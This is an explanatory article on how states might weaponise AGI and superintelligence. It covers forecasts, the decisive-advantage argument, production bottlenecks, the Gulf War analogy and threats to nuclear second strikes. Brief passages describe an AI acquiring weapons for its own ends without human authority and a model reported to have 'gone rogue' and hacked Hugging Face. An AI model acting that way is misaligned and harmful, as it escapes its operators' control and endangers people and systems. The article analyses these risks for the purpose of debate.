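# The Military Use of Superintelligence and the Pressure to Weaponise AGI

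## What it means to weaponise AGI, and how the prediction can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Many strategists and AI researchers predict that governments will use such a system, or the superintelligence that might follow it, for war. Many copies of a system that works faster than human scientists, engineers, hackers and staff officers could give its holder a large military lead, perhaps one that no rival could overcome. Every government therefore has a reason to try to build it first, and to arm in the meantime in case it does not succeed. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds the possibility, absent from older arms races, that the AI itself might win.

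### The terms

Weaponising an AI system means using it to fight, to coerce, or to design or produce weapons. A model is weaponised if it turns satellite pictures into a list of targets, or if a government uses it to threaten a neighbour's power grid. An army that uses the same model to schedule dental appointments has not weaponised it. Some uses are judgement calls, such as planning fuel deliveries to a front line, and anyone who counts "military AI" has to decide whether to include them.

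AGI contrasts with narrow AI, which works only within one domain. A chess program, for example, can beat every grandmaster but cannot write a letter. A single system would be a candidate for AGI if it could draft a treaty, debug flight software and learn an unfamiliar branch of chemistry from its textbooks, each as well as a good professional. Rendall and colleagues set a higher bar than "capable humans". They define AGI as performing most cognitive tasks at least as well as the *most competent* people. This difference in definition can move a forecast by years.

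Superintelligence, or ASI, is AI far more capable than humans across almost all cognitive work. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass any person at every intellectual activity. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* pairs Good's phrase with MIT professor Max Tegmark's example of a cluster of AIs that are together smarter than all eight billion humans. A system that outdoes every mathematician but struggles with common sense would not qualify, because it is superhuman only at mathematics.

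An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems improving AI. Suppose a model writes better training software than human engineers do. The engineers use that software to train a successor that writes even better training software, and each round takes less time than the last. Rendall and colleagues extend the loop to designing and manufacturing AI chips, and they think its early stages are arguably visible in the work coding agents already do for AI engineers. They name the philosopher David Thorstad among the strongest critics of the idea. Other sceptics accept that AI may have brilliant ideas but point out that these must still go through procurement, production and adoption, which are all slow.

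A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals if it chooses. A state would have one if it could shut down every rival's command networks and air defences in one morning without facing serious retaliation, even if it never did so. Having somewhat better drones than its neighbours would not be enough. Whether superintelligence would provide such a lead is contested, and the question has its own literature.

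A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. A model that finds security holes in a hospital's software so that the hospital can close them can also find those holes for an attacker. Tanks are easier to monitor because inspectors can count them and their purpose is clearly military. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

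### Three routes to a weapon

The prediction runs together several different events, and evidence for one of them may say little about the others.

States may arm with AI before AGI exists. In the plain sense, a state does this as soon as its armed forces use any AI system for fighting, coercion or making weapons. By that standard, the arming has already begun, since the Pentagon's AI office describes its job as supplying tools to "warfighters". The stronger claim is that states arm with AI because they expect AGI. This is harder to show, because armies buy useful software whether or not they believe in AGI. Good evidence would be a budget, order or deployment that officials justified by the race to AGI, or one they would have delayed if they had not expected AGI.

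A state may instead take over a civilian AGI project, when AGI arrives or afterwards. Three conditions must all be met. First, a civilian organisation, most likely a frontier laboratory (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models), has AGI or is about to achieve it. Second, a government gains the power to decide what the system does, by nationalising the company, compelling it, or using a contract that the company cannot in practice refuse. Third, the government then uses the system for fighting, coercion or weapons work. A ministry buying an ordinary subscription would not count, nor would a government seizing a laboratory and leaving it idle. The "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in 2024 is a borderline case. It would involve taking over civilian projects if the government assembled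 it from existing companies, but not if the government built AGI from scratch.

In the remaining route, an AI system acquires weapons for its own ends, without any government deciding that it should. Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger have argued that a self-improving AI would tend towards military power whatever its final aims. To count as a case of this route, a system must gain control of weapons, or some other means of coercion, without authority from any human, and hold or use them for a purpose its operators did not give it. This excludes a drone that mistakes a bus for a tank, which has malfunctioned, and a hacking agent that obeys a general, which is acting as the general's weapon. The attack of July 2026 on the AI company Hugging Face, which CBS News describes as the work of an OpenAI-tested model that "went rogue", comes closer because nobody had authorised it, but it is much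 more doubtful that breaking into a company's computers amounts to acquiring a weapon.

These routes can also combine, because a government that arms an AI system it cannot control makes it easier for the system to arm itself.

### "Super Intelligence" in Washington

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. In American official documents since then, "Super Intelligence" is a new name for AI and has almost nothing to do with superintelligence as defined above.

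Section 3 of the order, whose full text appears in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. The statute, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers any "machine-based system" that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans have set. On a natural reading, this includes spam filters. The change of name on 29 September did not make any system more capable or require any system to pass a test.

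Trump did give a reason that sounds like a claim about capability. The order's opening section says that today's systems far exceed what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" was first used, seventy years ago. But superintelligence is defined by comparison with human ability, so that claim could be true even if superintelligence is decades away. Hindustan Times reads the motive as public relations, at a time when 71% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll wanted stricter guardrails on AI. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos called it "just marketing" in remarks collected in The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* says current models are nowhere near what experts mean by the word. That is a journalist's judgment, and some researchers would dispute "nowhere near", but CBS News also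 treats superintelligence as something no one has achieved.

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that the order changes very little for now because it amends no statute and binds no private party. One provision that could matter later gave the president's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a new federal definition, although only Congress can enact one. If Congress did adopt a definition that included a capability threshold, the official term might start to indicate something about a system's capability.

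The armed forces have followed the order. In October the Marine Corps told its personnel to use the new term and said it covers the same technologies as before, under the same security, acquisition and responsible-use rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The same outlet reports that the Navy has sought "Super Intelligence" concepts for arranging the systems inside its next attack submarine, the SSN(X). The Navy was asking for AI tools, though a reader who knew only the older meaning of the term would think it wanted a superhuman mind to design the submarine.

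Then on 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which dates from December 2021, as the Super Intelligence Office. The department promised that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships would continue uninterrupted, according to its release, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (Newsroom America, 2026). The visible changes were a new logo, web address and social media accounts. *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that others want the office to tell the public more about itself, as its predecessor used to.

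The renaming is still evidence about the first route and the department's motives, though not about how capable the machines are. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, described its mission as using "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". Under the official definition, this means the Pentagon wants military dominance from AI of every level of capability.

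Two bills in Congress use the older meaning of superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced them in the week before Trump signed his order, to ban artificial superintelligence. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* says the ban would apply to AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields, or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. Under the White House's definition, the bills would appear to ban even spam filters. Neither has become law.

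### How long the "before" period might last

How long states have to arm before AGI depends on when it arrives, and forecasts range from "already" to mid-century or later. The forecasts also measure different things. NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away* points out that neither AGI nor superintelligence has an agreed threshold.

A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues is at the slow end of the forecasts here. As Rendall and colleagues report it, the respondents put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, which leaves a 50% chance that this happens later or never. The survey has the broadest sample of these forecasts but is also the oldest. Rendall and colleagues note that estimates have since fallen quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade.

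The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved its forecasts in more than one direction. In its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI takes over its own programming in 2027 and reaches superintelligence later that year. In December 2025 the group's model forecast superintelligence for 2034, as The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported, and Kokotajlo wrote that progress was "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. The group has since revised its figures again, and in September 2026 CBS News gave its range for superintelligence as one to ten years, or between 2027 and 2036.

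One of the shortest forecasts comes from Alex Turner, formerly a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who told the NDTV World Summit in 2026 that superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. He based this on AI's uneven abilities, which he called "spiky". He regards AI as already superintelligent in many ways at mathematics, but weak in some matters of common sense. In November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might come as soon as 2027, through a runaway loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

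Turner and the AI Futures Project give earlier dates for superintelligence than the 2023 respondents gave for something close to AGI, even though superintelligence is harder to achieve. The most likely explanation is that the fast forecasters expect an intelligence explosion, in which superintelligence would follow AGI so soon that it hardly matters which one they date. Someone who doubts the explosion has reason to date superintelligence much later and to expect a long period in which states have AGI but not superintelligence.

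Rendall and colleagues also mention a few writers who say AGI is already here. If those writers are right, the period before AGI is over, and armies that use today's models are already using AGI. If Turner's dates are right, a defence ministry has time to adopt software and little else. The survey's dates would give it about twenty years, enough to design forces around AI, debate them and perhaps negotiate limits.

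### What could count as evidence

Nobody has observed an agreed case of AGI in a war, so every test of the prediction is indirect.

Most writing on the subject starts with strategic argument, whose weakness is that its conclusions depend on its premises. Suppose the conclusion requires that AGI arrives, an intelligence explosion follows, one state stays ahead throughout, and its lead proves decisive. If each of these four steps has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four is only about 24% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), even though each step looks likely. Formal models help by making the premises explicit, but a model that assumes the winner takes everything will produce a race because of that assumption.

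History shows how governments and armies have behaved under real pressure, but the conclusion can depend on which cases are chosen. The atomic bomb suggests that governments weaponise whatever they can, while technologies that armies adopted late or gave up suggest a different pattern. No one knows which of these cases AGI resembles.

Laws and contracts record what governments and companies have permitted themselves to do, and they are public more often than military plans. But a party can waive or reinterpret a restriction, and a permission may go unused for years.

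Tests of AI models measure behaviour directly, but in artificial settings where the network is simulated and the model may treat the task as a puzzle. Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of AI capability as imprecise and often off target. Evidence from actual war doesn't depend on artificial settings, but the systems used fall short of AGI, at least on most views, and much of the information comes from armies and suppliers with a stake in how well the systems appear to work.

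Expert surveys record opinions about AI, which have shifted a good deal since 2023. War games put people under pressure similar to that of a crisis, but their results depend on the rules. If the designer decides that the first AGI can find every enemy submarine, the players will probably race to build it. The game can show how people behave when they believe AGI has this ability, but it isn't evidence that AGI would have it.

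## Why superintelligence is expected to bring military superiority

The strategic argument is short, and most of its defenders leave part of it unstated. In full it has five premises:

1. AI speeds up research. Once AI systems can do scientific work, their owner can run millions of copies of them day and night.
2. Faster research includes weapons research. A system that can design a better battery can also design a better torpedo.
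3. A small lead in time becomes a large lead in weapons, because the leader gets through years of ordinary progress in each month that its rival is behind.
4. A large lead in weapons wins wars, or makes them unnecessary because the weaker side gives in.
5. States know this and will act on it.

If all five hold, states will try to reach superintelligence first and will turn it to military use once they have it.

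The argument also assumes that the builders stay in control of what they build. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses this assumption to separate people who expect one state to dominate the rest (the "dominance doctrine") from people who expect humanity to lose control altogether. A third camp, the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over much human work but doubts that it will produce any weapon that lets one actor prevail over all the others. People in this camp can accept premises 1 and 2, and mostly dispute premises 3 and 4.

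### How the argument developed

Premise 5 came first, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge presented at a NASA symposium. He said he would be surprised if machines of greater than human intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030, and he thought governments could not stop this even if all of them understood the threat and were in deadly fear of it. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a state that forbids such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), he listed the "chaotic climax of a military arms race" among the ways an abrupt takeoff might happen.

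Vinge's essay explains why states would race to build superintelligence, but it gives no reason to expect that even the winner would control it. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins.

The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, by the blogger pimpale, Bostrom meant the ability to set up a "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency, and so to "dictate the future". Bostrom distinguished having such an advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale prefers a definition that requires both, because a weapon that its owner would never fire, even in retaliation, gives little leverage. By that test, a pathogen that kills almost everyone might be decisive for a terrorist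 group but useless to a democracy.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy instead distinguishes between decisive and "overwhelming" advantages. A state with a decisive advantage has almost no chance of failing in its aims, while one with an overwhelming advantage can also achieve them with almost no losses. A state with only a decisive advantage could defeat a rival but still lose cities or a great deal of trade, so it might well decide not to try.

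Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the most forceful version of the argument in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which pimpale says was widely read in the technology industry and in government. Aschenbrenner imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human scientist, compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. In his view, a lead of one to three years would then be decisive, and a lead of months might be enough if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. He admits that nobody knows the limits of science or the "many frictions" that could slow progress, but argues that weapons a few decades ahead of the other side's would be enough, even without godlike inventions.

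*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It warns that AI may lead to "superweapons", which it divides into two tiers. Lower-tier weapons give their owner "subnuclear dominance", the ability to subdue adversaries but not to take away their nuclear deterrent. Upper-tier weapons give a "strategic monopoly", in which the owner can also defeat that deterrent and so decide the fate of rivals. The paper compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and describes superintelligence less as a weapon than as a way to speed up all later military innovation.

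Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military, wrote the other. They list the sudden appearance of a "decisive wonder weapon" among five hard problems that AGI poses for national security. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, where he said only that AGI *might* produce such a weapon. But under the next problem on the list, he notes that in the history of military innovation, the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than being first to the breakthrough. If AGI follows that pattern, the race to invent it matters less than premise 3 implies.

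### The weapons

The three works name overlapping sets of weapons, most of them in a sentence or two.

| Weapon | Who names it | How it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling cyberattack | Mitre; Hendrycks and colleagues; *Situational Awareness* | AI finds and exploits flaws in so many networks at once that the victim loses its infrastructure, its armed forces' systems or its means of hacking back |
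| Drone swarms | *Situational Awareness*; Hendrycks and colleagues | Huge numbers of autonomous drones, some the size of a mouse, slip behind enemy lines to sabotage equipment or threaten leaders |
| "Transparent ocean" and similar surveillance | *Situational Awareness*; Hendrycks and colleagues | AI analyses readings from networks of sensors to find the submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding |
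| Near-perfect missile defence | *Situational Awareness*; Hendrycks and colleagues | Better tracking, and thousands of robot-built interceptors for each incoming missile, stop the enemy from striking back |
| New biological weapons | *Situational Awareness* | Faster biology yields pathogens that spread unnoticed before they kill, while the attacker withholds the cure |
| Electromagnetic pulse devices | Hendrycks and colleagues | A burst of energy burns out the enemy's electronics |
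| "Fog of war machine" | Hendrycks and colleagues | AI generates elaborate deceptions that hide the attacker's intentions and capabilities |
| Robot factories | *Situational Awareness* | Automated plants multiply and turn out drones and interceptors in numbers that no human workforce could match |

Aschenbrenner and the Hendrycks group both name specific weapons and add that there could be others nobody can yet imagine. Several of the named weapons matter mainly because they would threaten an enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, which is the strongest constraint on any attacker.

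The cyberattack differs from the rest because it consists almost entirely of software, so nobody would have to build a factory first. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. Such a model could search an enemy's networks for flaws and prepare what he calls a "splendid first cyber strike", which leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind.

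Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, is sceptical of wonder weapons in general but agrees that AGI would most plausibly outclass people at hacking. However, Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that no hacker can reliably cross an air gap, the physical separation of a computer from outside networks. He also notes that Russia has had every reason to use its whole cyber arsenal against Ukraine and has not disabled Ukrainian society. This shows how hard the task is for human hackers. It is weaker evidence about what a million tireless AI hackers could do, though they would face the same air gaps.

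pimpale argues that a list like this is worth taking seriously because an early superintelligence would reach the easier inventions first, and those are probably technologies that people already expect within a few decades. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, some thirty years before anyone built one. He did not know the mechanism, but he could foresee the weapon because he knew how much energy radium contained.

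In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares the debate to Calvinball, the comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if anyone may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them. Racing for such powers would not even make sense, since nobody could trust their own government with them. Fearon therefore starts from what AGI could not do. If a general chooses between several routes of attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can foresee the choice before the order goes out, because it has no access to the information it would need. Nor could AGI predict today whether two countries will be at war in a given year, because too many small, invisible events affect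 the outcome.

These limits do not rule out any weapon in the table, but they make it harder for a state to know in advance that one will work. That matters a lot if the state plans to use the weapon once, without a rehearsal, against a great power.

### From a lead in time to a lead in weapons

Premise 3 is a claim about how faster research multiplies a lead. If one state gets superintelligence six months before its rival, and the system does research 50 times faster than people do, the state can do 300 months, or 25 years, of ordinary research in that time. Its technology could then be as far ahead of its rival's as the aircraft of 1990 were ahead of those of 1965.

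Research is only part of making a weapon, though. Suppose that 30% of development time goes on testing and production that nobody can speed up, such as flight-testing missiles, starting production lines and training crews. A project that used to take 100 weeks would then take 30 weeks for the fixed part and 70 ÷ 50 = 1.4 weeks for the rest, or 31.4 weeks. The overall speed-up is 100 ÷ 31.4, or about 3.2 times, so the six-month lead is worth about 19 months of ordinary progress instead of 25 years.

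Computer scientists know this result as Amdahl's law. If *f* is the fixed share of the time and *s* is the speed-up of everything else, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*).

However large *s* becomes, the answer never exceeds 1 ÷ *f*. With a fixed share of 30%, even an infinitely fast researcher would stretch the six-month lead only to 20 months. Shrinking the fixed share does far more:

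| Share of development time that nobody can speed up | Overall speed-up, with research 50 times faster | What a six-month lead is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 times | 25 years |
| 5% | 14.5 times | about 7 years |
| 10% | 8.5 times | about 4 years |
| 30% | 3.2 times | about 19 months |
| 50% | 2 times | about 12 months |

All these figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast a superintelligence would do research, and the fixed share must differ greatly between a computer virus and a submarine. The formula can still help check other people's claims. Aschenbrenner's claim of a century of progress in under a decade implies an overall speed-up of more than ten times, which is possible only if the fixed share is below 10%. The share may be that low for software, but for a new class of missile it would require a transformation of testing and manufacturing as well as research.

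Aschenbrenner does expect that transformation, because he thinks AI will solve robotics and robot factories will then multiply rapidly. Developers could also replace some flight tests with simulations and run others in parallel. These changes would shrink the fixed share, but people would still have to build the first robot factories at today's speed.

Under the same assumptions, a six-month lead in superintelligence may give only a six-month lead in weapons. If a weapon would ordinarily take ten years to develop, including three that faster research cannot shorten, then research 50 times faster cuts the total to about three years and two months. The leader is still waiting for the weapon more than two and a half years after its rival gets superintelligence too. If the rival starts the same project at once, it fields its own version six months after the leader. That is a much shorter advantage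 than "25 years ahead" suggests, though it may be enough for an owner who is ready to use the weapon immediately.

### The Gulf War analogy

Aschenbrenner supports premise 4 with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. According to *Situational Awareness*, Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The Iraqis had also had ample time to dig in, and an attacker normally wants three to five times the manpower of an entrenched defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 dead and 31 tanks lost for the coalition, against 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost for Iraq. He attributes the result to guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better reconnaissance and tank sights that could see farther at night and in dust storms, and he treats the war as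 an example of a 20- to 30-year technological lead.

Military analysts have never agreed that technology explains Iraq's defeat. The Dupuy Institute's *Technology And The Human Factor In War* (2018) describes two camps. The "technocrats" believe that command of the air, stealth, guided missiles and electronics made Iraq's long combat experience against Iran irrelevant. The "humanists" grant that technology was important but give most of the credit to better training, skill and dedication.

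In *Victory Misunderstood*, Stephen Biddle (1996), a scholar of military power, rejects the two standard explanations for the coalition's one-sided victory in the Gulf War, its advanced weapons and Iraqi weakness. According to a summary in The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), he found that a major imbalance of skill interacted with advanced technology to produce the victory. The Iraqis made many errors, including preparing their defensive positions very poorly. A sight that can pick out a tank through a dust storm is most useful when the crew has left the tank exposed. Other scholars debated Biddle's account a year later in the journal that published it, so it isn't settled.

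If Biddle is right, the 1991 Gulf War shows how a 20- to 30-year lead works against an army that makes serious mistakes, but is poor evidence of how it would work against a competent one. The relative size of the two forces is also disputed. Biddle notes that some analysts who attribute Iraq's defeat to its own weakness include numerical inferiority in the theatre of war among the causes, whereas Aschenbrenner describes a coalition that could barely match its enemy in numbers.

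A defender of the analogy could reply that superintelligence would bring skill as well as equipment, since it could plan the campaign, train the crews and coordinate the attack better than any human staff. That seems fair, and it would reproduce the coalition's skill, which is half of Biddle's explanation. The other half is Iraqi mistakes, such as badly dug trenches. These are harder to reproduce because superintelligence can't guarantee that an opponent will make them, though a working "fog of war machine" might encourage some.

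The analogy also leaves out the step from designing weapons to fielding them. In 1991 the coalition's lead consisted of weapons it had already built and soldiers already trained to use them. Twenty-five years of research stored on a computer is a lead in designs, and how much of it reaches the battlefield depends on the fixed share. The Gulf War therefore supports premise 4 only if the most doubtful part of premise 3 is true.

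Weisiger expects AGI to widen the gap between modern armies and unprepared ones, but to make less difference against an advanced army that lacks it. Capable enemies avoid being predictable, so even a perfect strategist will sometimes lose. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 relied on deception and was enormously risky. French and British generals could have cut off the German columns coming through the Ardennes if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have identified the same one as the best gamble available, but the plan could still have failed.

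### Slow factories, stolen models and close followers

Production is the most obvious stage at which a lead in AGI could be lost. Fearon supposes that AGI produces a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work. Someone still has to turn the idea into factories and production processes, with "a thousand tiny policy decisions" along the way, and an army then has to make thousands more before its units can use the result. The people involved want different things and keep information to themselves. Fearon regards this as a hard constraint, like the impossibility of travelling faster than light, because mathematicians have proved limits on how well any procedure can combine the preferences of a group. The comparison goes too far, because those proofs rule out a perfect procedure but not one much faster than the Pentagon's.

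Fearon is more persuasive when he suggests that the largest military gains may go to whichever country uses AGI to make its arms industry radically more efficient. He thinks this depends more on a country's society and government than on its AI. A RAND analysis described in ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* gives a reason to care about output. In its central scenario, a swarm of 950 cheap, simple drones beats a force of individually better ones, according to a mathematical model that dates from the First World War. The best-known model of that period is Frederick Lanchester's square law, under which a force's strength rises in proportion to its quality but with the square of its numbers. A side with a third as many drones therefore needs each one to be nine times as effective to match its opponent. That favours a leader who already has Aschenbrenner's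 robot factories, while a leader with superb designs but ordinary factories could lose to a rival who builds more drones.

Aschenbrenner himself warns that spies could erase the lead. In 2024 he thought security at American laboratories was so weak that China could steal their key algorithms or the model's weights, the numbers that encode everything it has learned. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, perhaps with less caution. In the worked example, a rival that copies the system one month after it first runs cuts the lead from six months to one, and the research done in that time from 25 years' worth to about four, before any allowance for testing. *Situational Awareness* therefore calls for the laboratories to tighten security quickly.

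A rival that stole a model might still not be competitive if it had too few chips, as Delaney observes, because it could run fewer copies. Aschenbrenner does not count on such a shortage holding China back. He notes that China built roughly as much new electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and he thinks Chinese chips may be good enough.

Rivals might also keep up without stealing anything. When Bostrom wrote, some researchers expected AI to resemble a chess engine that could rewrite itself in hours or weeks, so that the first project to take off would leave the others behind. Today's language models need long training runs, so pimpale infers that the takeoff to superintelligence would last months or years. Several projects could then advance at the same time, none with a massive lead. According to Amadori and colleagues, believers in the dominance doctrine reply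 that once AI does the AI research, the better system improves faster and any gap can only grow. This argument assumes that the follower cannot copy the leader's methods, and that the leader's AI can get around shortages of chips and power. Much of the disagreement over premise 3 is about whether a lead would grow in this way.

A state that falls behind can still look for countermeasures. Weisiger notes that the growing importance of drones in Ukraine has led both sides to invest in defences, from targeted jamming to netting. Any system that gives one side an advantage becomes the other side's first target, so an AGI-equipped army would constantly need to replace lost systems and could fight only as fast as its factories supplied them. Fearon guesses that once several states have AGI, it would help defenders more than attackers in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground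 under increasingly accurate fire.

### Winning the war and getting the result

Even a complete military victory may not deliver what the victor wanted. Weisiger points out that the United States did not lack military power in Afghanistan or Iraq, yet it could not impose its preferred form of government on either country. He doubts that AI-written propaganda would change this, because even a perfectly worded message cannot persuade people to act against their core interests, and a population that suspects every friendly message of being machine-made may resist an occupier harder. Nuclear-armed states have also often struggled against opponents with no nuclear weapons.

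The objection is strong against anyone who expects superintelligence to make conquest easy, but weaker against the more limited aims of some theorists. For pimpale, an actor has a decisive advantage if it can stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while it continues to develop its own. That might mean destroying data centres and chip factories, which a foreign power can do without having to govern the country. Some proponents quoted by Amadori and colleagues hope to avoid even that. They want democracies to build a clear lead and then offer their rivals a settlement that shares the benefits of AI in exchange for limits on it. This version of premise 4, in which the lead makes war unnecessary, depends on the losing side believing that it has lost and that the winner will keep its promises. A ban would also have to last for decades, and enforcing it in a large, hostile country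 starts to resemble the kind of political task that Weisiger has in mind.

### Whether states believe it

Premise 5 can be true even if premises 3 and 4 are false, because governments act on their expectations. Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about AGI, regardless of what it can do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would favour the first mover recommended a more aggressive response. Weisiger thinks first-mover advantages would be small, and he expects military AI to destabilise politics only if leaders accept the claims he rejects.

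Some people who advise or write for the American armed forces take the prospect seriously. In a recorded statement published with his testimony, Mitre urged the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to let operators experiment with the technology. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, calls for a new philosophy of war so that the "Free World" can win the AGI race and survive the dangers that would remain afterwards.

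The evidence about China is mixed. According to The Diplomat, Chinese military documents on the Gulf War mention the need for better personnel, but their main lesson is about joint operations, and they were influenced by American analysts who saw the war as a technological revolution. An army that sees the war this way should find premise 4 easy to accept. Delaney thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. But he adds that influential people in China seem more likely than those in the United States to doubt that language models will ever lead to superintelligence. If they keep that view and it is wrong, China could be surprised by a race it had not joined.

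## Whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent

The strategic argument is weakest when the enemy has nuclear weapons. Such a country could lose its army and still destroy several of the victor's cities within the hour, so better tanks and drones do not make it safe to conquer. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a determined great power could have overrun a country that small unless a powerful ally defended it. North Korea's warheads now protect it from invasion, and the United States, with thousands more warheads, has failed to stop it from building them.

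Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, in which size and strength count most. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war, and the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. A nuclear deterrent therefore protects what a country values most, such as its territory and government, but it may not protect minor interests, because few leaders would risk their cities for them.

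Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) regards such deterrence as central to why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. If superintelligence let one state remove its rivals' second-strike capability, that state could conquer or coerce any of them. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* counts this power as a decisive strategic advantage, and *Situational Awareness* predicts that superintelligence would provide it. If second strikes remain possible, losing the race is much less frightening because, as *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out, the winner could not dominate the losers, who might catch up.

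Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, wrote about the question in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and discussed it again in an interview that Luisa Rodriguez recorded that November for 80,000 Hours. They describe three ways to take away a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all of the rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down whatever the rival launches. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to locate, so most of the argument about the first method concerns submarines and mobile launchers.

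### Finding submarines

Radar hardly works through seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it. Shipping adds more noise every year, and builders keep making submarines quieter. Winter-Levy says nuclear submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide.

AI could help find submarines by combining weak evidence from several kinds of sensor. Besides sonar, a navy could use instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the local magnetic field. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, proposes two large groups of satellites. One group would use radar to look for the faint wake that a moving submarine can leave on the surface, by day or night and in any weather. The other would use laser pulses, which can detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres,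 but only under clear skies. Both groups would detect a submarine only intermittently, so underwater drones would have to follow it between detections. Today's drones have little endurance and cannot communicate covertly over long distances, and Winter-Levy thinks that watching even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

The defender can jam the sensors, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines close to home, where their own sensors can help protect them. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the great powers could even station missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy forces could not hunt them.

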